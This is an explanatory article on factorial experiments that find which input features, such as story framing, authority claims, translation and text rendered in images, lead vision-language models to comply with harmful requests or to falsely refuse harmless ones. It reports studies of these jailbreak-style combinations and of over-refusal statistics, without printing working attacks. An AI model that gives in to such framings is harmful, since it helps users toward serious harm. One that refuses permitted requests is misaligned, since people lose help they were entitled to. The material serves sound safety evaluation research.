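# Using factorial designs to find which input features cause AI safety failures

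## What does it mean for an input feature to cause a safety failure?

A factorial experiment varies several conditions in combination to find out which ones affect the result. Agricultural researchers developed the method in the 1920s and 1930s, and AI safety researchers now apply it to the inputs of language models and of vision-language models, which take text together with images and sometimes video. Developers train these models to refuse requests for help with serious harm and to answer ordinary ones. The models still sometimes help with serious harm or refuse ordinary requests, and factorial experiments are one way to find out which input features cause these failures.

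Suppose a user asks a vision-language model for instructions it should not give. The user puts the request inside a short story and attaches a photograph of an official-looking permit, and the model answers in full. Perhaps it would have answered the same request in plain words with no picture, in which case the weakness is in how it handles that subject. The story might have caused the failure, or the permit, or the presence of any picture at all. Or the model might have refused the request with only the story or only the permit, and answered only because it had both. The failure is consistent with all of these explanations, and a developer needs to know which one is true to repair the model.

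### Two kinds of refusal failure

Unsafe compliance means giving substantive help with a harmful request. False refusal, which many papers call over-refusal, means declining a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill garden weeds. Researchers need to measure both because a model that refused everything would never comply unsafely but would be useless.

A response that doesn't refuse a harmful request isn't necessarily harmful. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) label refusals and unsafe compliance separately. They label a response a refusal if it declines, deflects or gives a safety warning in place of the content, and unsafe compliance if it contains operationally useful material that advances the harmful aim. In one test condition, which used English sentences with one part translated into Spanish and another into Chinese,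 84.7% of responses were refusals and 11.6% were unsafe compliance, so at least 3.7% were neither.

A response may be neither a refusal nor harmful because the model kept to generalities or misunderstood the question. When Zhou and colleagues separately asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models in their study, to restate what each prompt requested, it got both parts of the request right for 70.4% of the prompts. A drop in refusals among the rest could mean that the model no longer recognised what the user wanted.

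*MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and counts only scores of 4 and 5 as successful attacks. Warnings and high-level discussion do not count. The attack success rate, which most safety benchmarks report, is the share of harmful test inputs that end in unsafe compliance. *MMJailBench* also computes a rate that leaves out inputs the model misread, for instance because it could not make out the text in an image.

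The judge is the person or model that labels each response. It is usually another language model, since a large experiment can produce hundreds of thousands of responses. Zhou and colleagues compared two language-model judges with human annotators on 185 responses. The judges matched the human labels for refusal on 182 and 183 responses, and for unsafe compliance on 178 and 177.

That is good agreement, but judges can differ in how much detail they require before they call an answer harmful. In an earlier pilot by the same team, switching judges raised the measured rate of unsafe compliance on one set of responses from 6.4% to 17.4%. The estimated effect of translating the harmful part of the request changed much less, from 11.5 to 9.9 percentage points. A strict or lenient judge applies the same standard to both sides of a comparison, so changing the judge tends to affect comparisons less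 than absolute rates.

### Factors, levels and cells

A factor is an input feature that the experimenter sets, and a level is one of the values it can take. In the example above, wording is a factor with two levels (plain or story), and the picture is another (none or permit). A cell is a combination of one level from each factor, so this experiment has four cells. The base request is what the user asks for, which stays fixed while its presentation varies.

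Real experiments are bigger. Wang and colleagues present each of 272 harmful base requests in six framings, with five kinds of picture, and as either typed text or text rendered in an image. This gives 60 cells per base request and 16,320 inputs in all.

### Cause as a comparison

When we say that the permit caused the failure, we are comparing what the model did with what it would have done without the permit if everything else had stayed the same. The second half of the comparison is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened under different conditions.

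Nobody can observe the same person's outcomes under two alternative treatments. The textbook section *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of Joyce, a patient who lives another four years after the standard treatment but would have lived only one more year after a new kind of surgery. Her doctors never learn how long she would have lived after the surgery. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and medical trials work around it by comparing groups of different patients.

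A language model is much easier to study in this respect. The experimenter can send the story with the permit, open a new conversation, and send the story without it. As long as the system has no memory across conversations, nothing carries over from the first attempt to the second. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) similarly notes that when language models simulate survey respondents, researchers can show the same simulated person several versions of a message, which studies of real people rarely allow.

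For the opening example, the experimenter would run all four cells. The table shows how an idealised model, one that always responds to the same input in the same way, would behave in each cell under five explanations.

| Explanation | Plain, no picture | Plain, permit | Story, no picture | Story, permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model helps with this request anyway | helps | helps | helps | helps |
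| The story is enough, and the permit is irrelevant | refuses | refuses | helps | helps |
| The permit is enough, and the story is irrelevant | refuses | helps | refuses | helps |
| Either one is enough | refuses | helps | helps | helps |
| Only the two together are enough | refuses | refuses | refuses | helps |

The right-hand column is the failure that the user saw, and it is identical in every row. Starting from that failure and removing one feature at a time does not always settle the matter. If either feature is enough, the model still helps after the experimenter removes the permit, and it still helps after the experimenter puts the permit back and removes the story. Neither feature then seems to matter, although the model refuses once both are gone. Only the plain request with no picture separates this case from the one in which the model would have helped anyway. (To learn whether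 any picture would do as well as the permit, the experimenter would need a third level of the picture factor, such as a photograph of a beach.)

Most models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse an input on one run and help on the next. Researchers therefore have to compare failure rates with and without the permit, over repeated runs or many base requests. The model also has to stay the same between runs, which is not guaranteed when a company serves it over the internet. Zhou and colleagues tie their results for two of the models they tested to the date of the queries, 24 October 2026, because they accessed those models through general names and neither provider reported which exact version had answered.

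Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, limited the word "cause" to things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment. This rule appears in the online notes *Causes* under the heading "no causation without manipulation". An experimenter can manipulate the text of a prompt, but it is hard to change one feature and nothing else. A feature such as the user's apparent authority reaches the model only through particular words or images, and those have effects of their own.

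In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) switched the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased a sentence instead, the model changed its answer in 14.1% of cases, a statistically indistinguishable rate. Much of the apparent effect of gender may therefore have come from editing the text at all.

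Their remedy is to compare each deliberate change with a harmless rewording of about the same size. When they applied this comparison to an earlier dataset on medical models' sensitivity to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 statistical tests were significant. The comparison still detected gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies. None of these experiments concerned refusal, but the problem applies there too. If adding a story lowers a model's refusal rate by a few points, the experimenter should check whether an ordinary paraphrase does the same.

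### Confounding

Confounding occurs when two features change together, so nobody can tell from the data which one caused the outcome. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds this flaw in existing safety benchmarks for vision-language models, which pair harmful images with harmful text.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of pairs in which both the image and the text are harmful, and 2% of pairs in which both are innocent. The gap could come entirely from the text, entirely from the images, or from some mixture of the two. Testing another ten thousand pairs of the same two kinds would make the 90% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right. The benchmark lacks the mixed cases, which pair a harmful question with an innocent picture or an innocent question with a harmful picture. Li and colleagues built a benchmark, ViSafe-Eval,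 that includes them.

Wang and colleagues make a broader version of this complaint. In a typical benchmark, each harmful task has one fixed prompt and one fixed image, so the subject of the request, its framing, the content of the image and how the instruction is delivered all vary together. The resulting attack success rate fairly measures how often the model fails on that collection, but it gives little help in finding out why.

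Survey researchers have long had the same difficulty. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) discusses a well-known experiment in which respondents read a news story about either a Russian or a Mexican immigrant. The experimenters changed the man's face, name and country of origin together. Respondents may also have drawn conclusions about his education or religion, and the experiment could not show which of these they were reacting to.

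Even careful designs can leave some confounding. Zhou and colleagues tested whether it matters which part of a harmful request is in a foreign language, the part that specifies what the model should produce or the part that names the harmful content. They translated one part at a time, so each version had exactly one translated part. But the harmful content was longer, averaging 14.3 characters in Chinese against 5.3 for the other part. A difference between the two versions could therefore reflect either which part was in Chinese or how much Chinese there was, and Zhou and colleagues present their results with that limitation.

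### Where the method came from

A barley experiment laid out in 1852 at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, had mineral fertilisers in strips along the field and nitrogen fertilisers in strips across it, so the plots covered every combination. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who joined the station in 1919, supplied the theory behind such designs. Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, rejected the view of many researchers that an experiment should ask nature one question at a time, and wrote that nature "will best respond to a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire". According to Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments" by R.A. Fisher*, Fisher could not then have named a single successful experiment designed on his principles. Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, quoted the passage and explained a practical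 problem with separate trials. If one researcher tests fertilisers on a single variety of a crop, and another then finds a better variety, nobody knows whether the fertiliser results still hold. Yates also adopted Fisher's term "factorial design" and pointed to cotton-spinning experiments in which L. H. C. Tippett had studied three or four factors at once. Conjoint analysis, in which people judge profiles that differ in many attributes, has a separate history. Marketing researchers took it up in the early 1970s to study what consumers want, and sociologists developed a similar method in the same decade. Hainmueller and colleagues later connected it to the modern statistical theory of causation and applied it to political science. In one of their experiments, respondents acted as immigration officials and chose between pairs of applicants whose education, profession, country of origin and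 other attributes the researchers had randomised.

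## How does a factorial experiment separate main effects from interactions?

Models respond partly at random, so each cell of a real experiment contains a rate, such as unsafe compliance on 12% of runs, rather than a single "helps" or "refuses". Experimenters average these rates and take differences to separate main effects from interactions.

### A worked example

Suppose a team tests a vision-language model with three factors at two levels each. The phrasing of the request is either plain or reframed, for instance as part of a story. The carrier, meaning the form in which the words arrive, is either typed text or text rendered in an image. The third factor is motion: the visual that comes with the request is either a still or a video. This makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. The team sends the same harmful base requests through all eight and gets these rates of unsafe compliance (the figures are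 invented):

| | Plain, typed | Reframed, typed | Plain, rendered | Reframed, rendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still | 4% | 12% | 6% | 38% |
| Video | 5% | 13% | 9% | 41% |

The four reframed cells (12%, 38%, 13% and 41%) average 26%, and the four plain cells (4%, 6%, 5% and 9%) average 6%. The main effect of phrasing is the difference between these averages, 20 percentage points. Each group contains two typed and two rendered cells, and two stills and two videos, so neither the carrier nor motion can explain the difference.

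Grouping the same eight rates differently gives the other main effects. The rendered cells average 23.5% and the typed cells 8.5%, so the main effect of the carrier is 15 points. The video cells average 17% and the still cells 15%, so the main effect of motion is 2 points.

The 20-point main effect of reframing is the average of its effects on typed requests (8 points) and rendered ones (32 points). The interaction between phrasing and carrier is the difference between these effects, 32 − 8 = 24 points. Calculating it from the effects of the carrier gives the same answer, because rendering adds 3 points to a plain request and 27 to a reframed one, and 27 − 3 = 24.

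The other interactions are small. Reframing adds 20 points on average with a still and 20 with a video, so phrasing and motion do not interact. Rendering adds 14 points with a still and 16 with a video, an interaction of 2 points. There is no three-factor interaction, because the 24-point interaction between phrasing and rendering is the same for stills and videos.

The rate is around 40% when the request is both reframed and rendered, and never exceeds 13% otherwise, so a developer should start with that combination. From the main effects alone, the developer might conclude that the model has one weakness for reframed requests and another for rendered text.

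### The general formulas

*Causal inference from $2^k$ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin, 2012) defines these effects for any number of two-level factors. The definitions are based on potential outcomes, which are the outcomes the same unit would have under each alternative treatment. With $K$ factors there are $2^K$ combinations of levels, and $Y_i(z)$ is the outcome that unit $i$ would have under combination $z$. In a refusal experiment, the unit can be a base request, and the outcome can be the probability that the model complies with it unsafely.

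Each combination $z$ is a list of −1s and +1s, one for each factor, with −1 for the low level (say, plain) and +1 for the high level (reframed). The main effect of factor $A$ for unit $i$ is then

$$\text{main effect of } A = \frac{1}{2^{K-1}} \sum_z z_A \, Y_i(z).$$

The sum adds the outcomes in the half of the cells where $A$ is high and subtracts those in the half where $A$ is low. Each half has $2^{K-1}$ cells, so dividing by $2^{K-1}$ turns the two totals into averages.

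For the interaction between $A$ and $B$, the sign of each cell is the product of its signs for $A$ and $B$, $z_A z_B$, so a cell is positive when both factors are high or both are low, and negative otherwise. In the example, the positive cells add up to 4 + 5 + 38 + 41 = 88 and the negative cells to 12 + 13 + 6 + 9 = 40, a difference of 48.

Conventions differ on what to divide this number by. Dasgupta and colleagues use $2^{K-1}$ again, which is 4 in the example, and so their interaction is 12 points, half the difference between the two phrasing effects. Dividing by $2^{K-2}$ gives the whole difference:

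$$\text{interaction of } A \text{ and } B = \frac{1}{2^{K-2}} \sum_z z_A z_B \, Y_i(z).$$

This is the 24 points calculated above, and "interaction" means this full difference of differences from here on. Anyone comparing interactions across papers should check the convention, since a factor of two can easily pass for a real disagreement. (Readers who consult the 2012 paper should also know that its two-factor example misprints the signs for the interaction. They should be +1, −1, −1, +1.)

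Three factors give three main effects, three two-factor interactions and one three-factor interaction. These seven effects and the overall mean contain the same information as the eight cell rates. For example, the rate for a reframed, rendered request with a video is the overall mean of 16%, plus half of each main effect (adding 10, 7.5 and 1 percentage points) and a quarter of each interaction (adding 6, 0 and 0.5), which gives 41%.

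### Averages over requests and over levels

Dasgupta and colleagues define each effect for a single unit, then average over units. They complain that textbooks usually go straight to the estimates, or to the coefficients of a regression model, and give less attention to the quantities being estimated.

This matters for refusal because base requests differ so much. A main effect of 20 points could mean that reframing makes every request 20 points more likely to be answered, or that one request in five goes from always refused to always answered while the rest do not change. The experimenter can tell which is true by running each base request many times in every cell and estimating a separate effect for each request. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that the median or the spread of these unit-level effects is sometimes more meaningful than their average.

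Their notation also assumes that each level has only one version. If "reframed" means a short story for some requests and a mock exam question for others, $Y_i(\text{reframed})$ is ambiguous, and the measured effect mixes the effects of two treatments.

The main effect is also an average over the levels of the other factors, weighted by the proportions the experimenter chose. The lecture notes *Multi-Factor Experiments* explain that this is harmless if those proportions match the population of interest, but otherwise the analyst may need to look at the interactions. In the invented experiment, reframing has an effect of 8 points on typed requests and 32 points on rendered ones, and equal weights give an average of 20. If 95% of the requests that a deployed model receives are typed, the average effect on its traffic is 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 32 = 9.2 points, less than half of the 20 points in the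 experiment. Without an interaction, the weights would make no difference. Conjoint designs make the choice of weights explicit.

### Changing one factor at a time

Changing one factor at a time would miss the interactions in this example. The plain, typed request with a still has a rate of 4%. Reframing alone raises the rate to 12%, rendering alone to 6% and video alone to 5%, so the three effects appear to be 8, 2 and 1 points. From these, a tester would predict a rate of 4 + 8 + 2 + 1 = 15% for the reframed, rendered request with a video, but the true rate is 41%. The tester might well also drop the carrier from further study because its effect looked so small.

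Daniel (1973), in *One-at-a-Time Plans*, wrote that one-at-a-time experiments are economical when random error is small compared with the expected effects, but that their estimates may be biased, usually in ways that two-factor interactions can describe. In the example, the bias arises because the tester measures the effect of phrasing only where the carrier and motion are at their low levels. The estimate is therefore the main effect minus half of each interaction that involves phrasing, or 20 − 12 − 0 = 8. For the carrier, the same calculation gives 15 − 12 − 1 = 2.

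Daniel's remedy was to add a few well-chosen runs. Here, one more cell would expose the problem. The tester's figures add up to a predicted rate of 4 + 8 + 2 = 14% for a reframed, rendered request with a still, but the actual rate is 38%. The 24-point gap is the interaction.

One-at-a-time testing also needs more runs. Suppose that the result of a single run has variance $\sigma^2$ in every cell, and that a factorial experiment on $k$ two-level factors has $N$ runs in total. Each main effect compares the mean of $N/2$ runs with the mean of the other $N/2$, so its variance is

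$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{N}.$$

A one-at-a-time experiment has $k+1$ cells, the baseline and one for each factor. With $m$ runs per cell, each estimated effect is the difference between two means of $m$ runs and has variance $2\sigma^2/m$. This equals the variance in a factorial with $N$ total runs, $4\sigma^2/N$, when $m = N/2$. The one-at-a-time experiment then needs $(k+1)N/2$ runs, $(k+1)/2$ times as many as the factorial.

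A factorial experiment needs fewer runs than one-at-a-time testing to estimate main effects with the same precision, because every run contributes to every main effect. In one-at-a-time testing, a run that changes the carrier doesn't help estimate the effect of phrasing. One-at-a-time testing therefore needs twice as many runs for three factors and four times as many for seven. *Design of Experiments* (2024), in the Kirk-Othmer Encyclopedia of Chemical Technology, gives the three-factor comparison as 16 runs against 8 for the factorial design.

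The advantage is somewhat smaller in practice. A tester who runs the baseline more often than the other cells can bring the ratio down to $(1+\sqrt{k})^2/4$, or about 1.9 for three factors. The noise also differs between cells. The variance of a yes-or-no result is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.04 at a rate of 4% and 0.24 at 41%, so the cells near the baseline are the least noisy. With the invented rates and equal numbers of runs per cell, the ratio for phrasing falls from 2 to about 1.25, and for the carrier the one-at-a-time test needs slightly fewer runs. But that test would precisely estimate the carrier's effect as 2 points, even though the carrier adds 26 or more once the request is reframed.

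Czitrom (1999), in *One-Factor-at-a-Time Versus Designed Experiments*, uses industrial examples to argue against changing one factor at a time. In one example, an engineer planned three runs to compare a standard and a new process for annealing wafers, which differed in pressure and temperature. No run combined the new pressure with the standard temperature. With that fourth combination included, the engineer could use all 48 wafers to estimate the effect of temperature, and could also estimate its interaction with pressure. In another example, six one-at-a-time runs on time and temperature could not reveal their interaction, while a factorial design with four runs could. Czitrom adds that designed experiments cover a larger region of the possible conditions, which helps predict the results of untested combinations.

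For language models, missing the interaction is the more serious of the two problems. A tester can often do twice as many runs, but they won't find the 41% by testing only the baseline cell and its three neighbours, however many runs they do.

### When changing one factor at a time works well

In *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer (2003) defend an adaptive version of this method for engineers who care more about improving a product than about measuring effects. The engineer changes one factor, keeps the change only if the result improves, and then moves on to the next factor.

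Frey and colleagues simulated this adaptive procedure on 66 outcomes from 27 published full factorial experiments. They compared it with small fractional factorial designs that used the same number of runs, and scored each method by the percentage of the possible improvement it achieved. When interactions accounted for more than half of the variation between cells and there was no random error, the adaptive method scored 80% and the fractional designs 39%. When interactions accounted for less than a tenth, the scores were 100% and 99%. Random error lowered the adaptive method's score more. When the error was as large as the effects and interactions were mild, the adaptive method scored 69% and the fractional designs 75%.

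In one of the 27 experiments, engineers wanted to minimize the porosity of a sprayed alumina coating. Porosity averaged 6.03% across the cells and was 1.02% in the best cell. Without random error, the fractional designs always led to a setting with 2.13% or 2.17% porosity. The adaptive method sometimes found the best cell and averaged 1.5%.

An adaptive search would also do well on the invented example if the aim were to find the highest rate of unsafe compliance. Reframing raises the rate from 4% to 12%, so the tester keeps it. Adding rendering raises the rate to 38%, and adding video raises it to 41%. The tester has then found the worst of the eight cells after testing only four.

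However, the sizes of the steps depend on their order. If the tester reframes the text first, reframing adds 8 points and rendering then adds 26. If the tester renders it first, rendering adds 2 points and reframing then adds 32. The tester reaches the same cell either way, but would attribute most of the increase to rendering in the first case and to reframing in the second. Frey and colleagues accept that the method cannot resolve interactions, but suggest that it may still exploit them.

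The search can also miss a failure entirely. If the failure occurs only when the story and the permit are both present, the tester adds the story, sees no change and removes it, then does the same with the permit, and never tries the two together.

The evidence is also limited because none of the experiments had more than six factors, and the comparison was with small fractional designs, which can make an interaction between two factors look like the main effect of a third. A full factorial does not have that problem. With eight cells, a team can run all of them and see which is worst.

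The data also suggest that sizeable interactions are common, at least in engineering. Interactions accounted for more than a quarter of the variation between cells in 31 of the 66 outcomes, although Frey and colleagues warn that their method may overstate the share. In the invented example, interactions account for only 19% of the variation, which Frey and colleagues would class as moderate, but that was enough to make the prediction 15% when the true rate was 41%.

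### Percentage points or log-odds

The effects so far have been in percentage points, but many studies use log-odds because logistic regression, the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, works on that scale. If the rate is $p$, the odds are $p/(1-p)$ and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, a rate of 4% has −3.18 and a rate of 38% has −0.49. The formulas for main effects and interactions are the same, with log-odds in place of rates.

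The choice of scale can change how large an interaction appears. Among the stills in the example, reframing adds 8 percentage points for a typed request and 32 for a rendered one, which is four times as much. In log-odds, it adds 1.19 and 2.26, so the interaction is still present, but the second effect is slightly less than twice the first.

The interaction can be zero or change sign if the rates are different. The next table keeps three of the still cells unchanged (4%, 12% and 6%) and varies the rate for the reframed, rendered request.

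| Rate when reframed and rendered | Interaction in points | Interaction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | +24 | +1.08 |
| 17.3% | +3.3 | 0 |
| 16% | +2 | −0.09 |
| 14% | 0 | −0.25 |

At 16%, one analyst could correctly report that rendering strengthens the effect of reframing, while another could correctly report from the same data that rendering weakens it. The disagreement can be much larger. Suppose reframing raises the rate from 2% to 12% for typed requests and from 40% to 60% for rendered ones. Its effect in percentage points is then twice as large for rendered requests, but it multiplies their odds by only 2.25, compared with 6.7 for typed requests.

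This ambiguity arises only when the factor changes the rate in the same direction at both levels of the other factor. If reframing raises the rate for typed requests and lowers it for rendered ones, the two factors interact on both scales, because a higher rate always has higher log-odds.

An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, found an interaction of this kind. They gave six language models about 30,000 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese, and measured how often a model gave in to a wrong answer the user had suggested, rather than how often it refused. The design was a full factorial with five two-level factors, which made 32 cells. One factor was whether the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) put truth or the user's satisfaction first. The other four were manipulative phrasings, each present or absent.

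One of these phrasings, called reality denial, pressed the model to accept the user's version of the facts. Its main effect on deference in Gemini 2.5 Pro was small and not statistically significant, but its interaction with the system prompt was large. According to the fitted coefficients, reality denial multiplied the odds of deferring by about 3.6 when the system prompt put truth first, and by about 0.4 when it put satisfaction first. These effects nearly cancelled in the average, so someone who looked only at the main effect would have concluded that the phrasing hardly mattered.

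An and colleagues code levels as −1 and +1, so the change in log-odds between two levels is twice the reported coefficient. A difference of differences is four times the reported interaction. For three open-weight Qwen3 models, the interactions with the system prompt were mostly close to zero, and An and colleagues describe the factors as roughly additive on the log-odds scale. These factors would not generally be additive in percentage points, because the same shift in log-odds changes a rate of 50% much more than a rate of 5%.

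The best scale depends on the purpose. Percentage points suit a developer who wants to know how many more harmful answers a feature will cause. In percentage points, the average of the effects on individual requests also equals the effect on the average rate, which isn't generally true in log-odds. Suppose reframing raises the rate of harmful answers from 10% to 50% for one request and from 50% to 90% for another. It multiplies the odds by 9 for each request, but the average rate rises from 30% to 70%, which multiplies the odds by only 5.4. In percentage points, the effect is 40 for each request and for the average.

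Log-odds are more useful for comparing an effect across models or requests with very different baseline rates. Dasgupta and colleagues note that effects are traditionally defined as differences of averages but can be defined in other ways, such as a difference in the logarithms of the averages.

A team should choose which scale to use before seeing the results. *Multi-Factor Experiments* gives similar advice about whether to include interactions in a model, since analysts who decide after testing the data will understate their uncertainty. Publishing the rate in every cell also helps, because readers can calculate the effects on either scale.

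### Floor and ceiling effects

Effects are hard to detect when the failure rate is near 0% or 100%. In the example, reframing a typed request with a still multiplied the odds of unsafe compliance by about 3.3, which raised the rate from 4% to 12%. The same change in odds would raise a rate of 50% to 77%, but a rate of 0.1% only to 0.3%, and a rate of 98% only to 99.4%. With 300 runs in each cell, an increase from 0.1% to 0.3% means an expected 0.3 failures before reframing and 1 after, a difference too small to detect.

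This problem is common in refusal experiments because well-trained models refuse most plainly harmful requests nearly every time. A factor may appear to have no effect either because the model is robust to it or because the baseline failure rate is so low that a real shift produces too few failures to measure.

A floor can also create a misleading interaction. If a model refuses every typed request, plain or reframed, but complies with 2% of plain rendered requests and 10% of reframed rendered ones, reframing seems to matter only for rendered text. It may have raised the log-odds of compliance just as much for typed requests while leaving both rates too low to measure.

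Switching to log-odds does not solve this, because the log-odds of an observed rate of 0% are minus infinity. Analysts often add 0.5 to the counts of both failures and refusals to get a finite number. With that correction, 100 refusals out of 100 give log-odds of failure of −5.3, and 1,000 out of 1,000 give −7.6, so the estimate depends largely on the number of runs.

It is better to address the problem in the experiment's design. A team can run a pilot and choose base requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, so that the rate can rise or fall. The resulting effects apply to borderline requests and may not hold for requests that the model almost always refuses. A graded outcome, such as the 1-to-5 harmfulness scale that Wang and colleagues use, can also detect changes below the threshold for unsafe compliance. For example, the model might flatly refuse a plain request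 but discuss the subject in general terms when the request is reframed.

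## How are content, phrasing and modality turned into factors that can be varied separately?

In the invented experiment, only the phrasing of the requests changed, from plain to reframed. Real inputs are harder to control. A reframed request is usually longer than a plain one, and rendering a request as an image also adds an image to the input. For each feature, the table lists possible levels, what the experimenter should hold constant, and what tends to change by accident.

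| Factor | Possible levels | What should stay fixed | What tends to change by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | A harmful request and a harmless twin, or several degrees of severity | Subject, type of task, grammar, length, any picture | Alarming or reassuring words |
| Phrasing | Command, question, story, translation, claim of authority | What the user is asking for | Length, formality, sometimes the request itself |
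| Modality | Typed text, text rendered in an image, typed text with a picture | The words and their position in the input | Presence of an image, input length, legibility |

### Content: harmful requests and their twins

To measure the effect of content, an experimenter needs pairs of requests that differ in harm but in little else. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) pairs a request for help with embezzling from an employer with one about handling the employer's money honestly, and both open with the same words. It also uses five similarly worded requests of increasing severity, from planning a monthly budget to laundering money, which can show whether refusals rise gradually or jump at some point. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) keeps the same named event or institution in both requests but changes what the user wants from a factual explanation to persuasive writing.

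Adding a word like "safely" or "honestly" to make a twin harmless creates a second difference between the two requests. *The Safety Operator* (2026) reports that models almost never refuse harmless requests with explicit protective wording, such as questions about security measures. Its 200 pairs therefore use harmless requests that are ambiguous, educational or narrative and share sensitive keywords with their harmful partners. Models refuse about 18–20% of these harmless requests. If the twins had reassuring wording, an experiment would overstate the effect of harm itself, and the false refusal rate would be too low for any other factor to reduce it much.

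Alarming words cause the opposite problem. *Safety for Whom?* includes a grid of harmless requests that use such words innocently, such as "shoot" in a competitive game or "morphine" in academic chemistry. If an experimenter also has harmful requests with and without alarming words, they can treat vocabulary as its own factor and separate its effect from that of harm.

Many studies use separate collections of harmful and harmless requests instead of twins, which limits what they can compare. For example, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) reworded 370 harmful requests in four ways in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, the predecessor of the component-translation study described below. Depending on the model, 5–13% of the requests got a safe response in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one rewording. Among 250 harmless requests from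 another source, 6–18% changed from answered to refused. The two ranges look similar, but Zhou and colleagues treat the comparison as only suggestive because the collections cover different topics.

### Phrasing: kinds of wording and individual sentences

Each level of phrasing is a kind of wording that the experimenter has to define precisely enough for someone else to write new examples. Grammar provides clear definitions. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each of 100 harmful commands and 100 related harmless ones in seven other grammatical forms, including conditional sentences and questions in the past and future tense. They checked samples of each form by hand. Because they rewrote the harmless requests in the same way, the experiment can show whether a form changes refusals in general or only for harmful requests.

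The experimenter should also write the rewordings in advance. Some studies instead tell the tested model to translate or rephrase a harmful request and then answer it. If the model refuses, it may be refusing to translate, and if its answer is useless, the cause may be a bad translation. In the predecessor study, Zhou and colleagues sent the same prepared text to every model. They produced three of their four rewordings with translation software and simple rules, because language models often refuse to rewrite harmful text. For the paraphrases, they translated each request into a language very different from English, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back again, then flagged paraphrases that were nearly identical to the original or very different from it.

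Each level needs several wordings. If "claim of authority" always means one sentence, the experiment measures the effect of that sentence, and adding more base requests only makes the measurement more precise. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, found that small models refused harmless requests more often when the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or legal counsel for a supreme court. They then paraphrased both claims and repeated the test on 200 requests in one category. Llama 3.1 8B refused almost the same number of requests under the two versions of the lawyer claim, 11 and 12. For Apertus 8B the numbers were 34 and 57. Both versions raised refusals well above the level with no claim, but a researcher who tested only one could have badly misjudged the size of the effect.

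Kucherenko and colleagues conclude that the claim of authority, rather than the surface form of the prompt, drives the effect. Their paraphrases don't fully establish this because they matched the originals in length and style, so perhaps any long, formal opening would have a similar effect. An experimenter could test this by adding a level with an equally long and formal opening that claims no authority.

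If each level has several wordings, the experimenter can rotate them across the base requests and check that levels differ more from each other than wordings within the same level do.

### Modality: separating the words from the image

Li and colleagues' ViSafe-Eval benchmark pairs harmful and harmless text with eight image conditions: no image, a blank image, random noise, a harmless photograph, a harmful picture, and text rendered in standard lettering, in handwriting or as a poster. It combines these with three kinds of typed query for each of 472 harmful aims, which gives about 11,300 inputs per model.

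Rendering text as an image turns the words into pixels and also adds an image to the input. Adding even a blank image changes how often many models refuse, so typed text with a blank image is a better baseline for rendered text than typed text alone.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, go further in separating the possible effects of an image. They compare a blank canvas with an everyday photograph to see whether the image's content matters. In another condition they rotate twenty photographs across the requests, for the same reason that a phrasing level needs several sentences. They also vary the size and number of blank images. Images in their experiments lengthen the input by between 194 and 4,160 tokens (the units into which a model divides its input), so they also test neutral filler text with the same number of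 tokens and no image. Most of the models place the image after the request, so they test the filler after the request as well as before it.

When a request is rendered as an image, the typed instruction that accompanies it can affect the result, which is easy to overlook. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave models school mathematics problems as typed text and as images. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 95% when the problem and instruction were both typed, and also when both were in the image. It solved 4% when the problem was in the image but the instruction was typed. Comparing only the fully typed version with the mixed one would have suggested that the model could not handle rendered text.

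### Manipulation checks

A manipulation check tests whether changing a factor's level changed only the intended feature. For phrasing, this mainly means checking that the reworded request keeps the original intent. In the predecessor study by Zhou and colleagues, a language model rated the intent as preserved in 91.9% of paraphrases, 93.8% of Chinese translations and 94.1% of sentences that mixed the two languages, but in only 82.4% of indirect or hypothetical questions. DeepSeek-V3's unsafe compliance fell from 18.9% for the original requests to 6.8% for these questions. Part of that fall may have occurred because some of the questions had lost their harmful intent.

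The experimenter should check that the tested model can read rendered text, rather than rely on a person's judgment. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images with sharply outlined text on top of softly shaded text. People could read both layers, but at full resolution the six models tested almost never extracted all of the shaded text.

The usual way to check that a model can read the text in an image is to ask it to transcribe the image. In a safety experiment, however, the model may refuse to transcribe a harmful request that it can read. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tests models on moral dilemmas, some of the failures on the text-recognition check were refusals to answer. Asking the model to transcribe the harmless twin, rendered in the same font and size, would largely avoid this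 problem.

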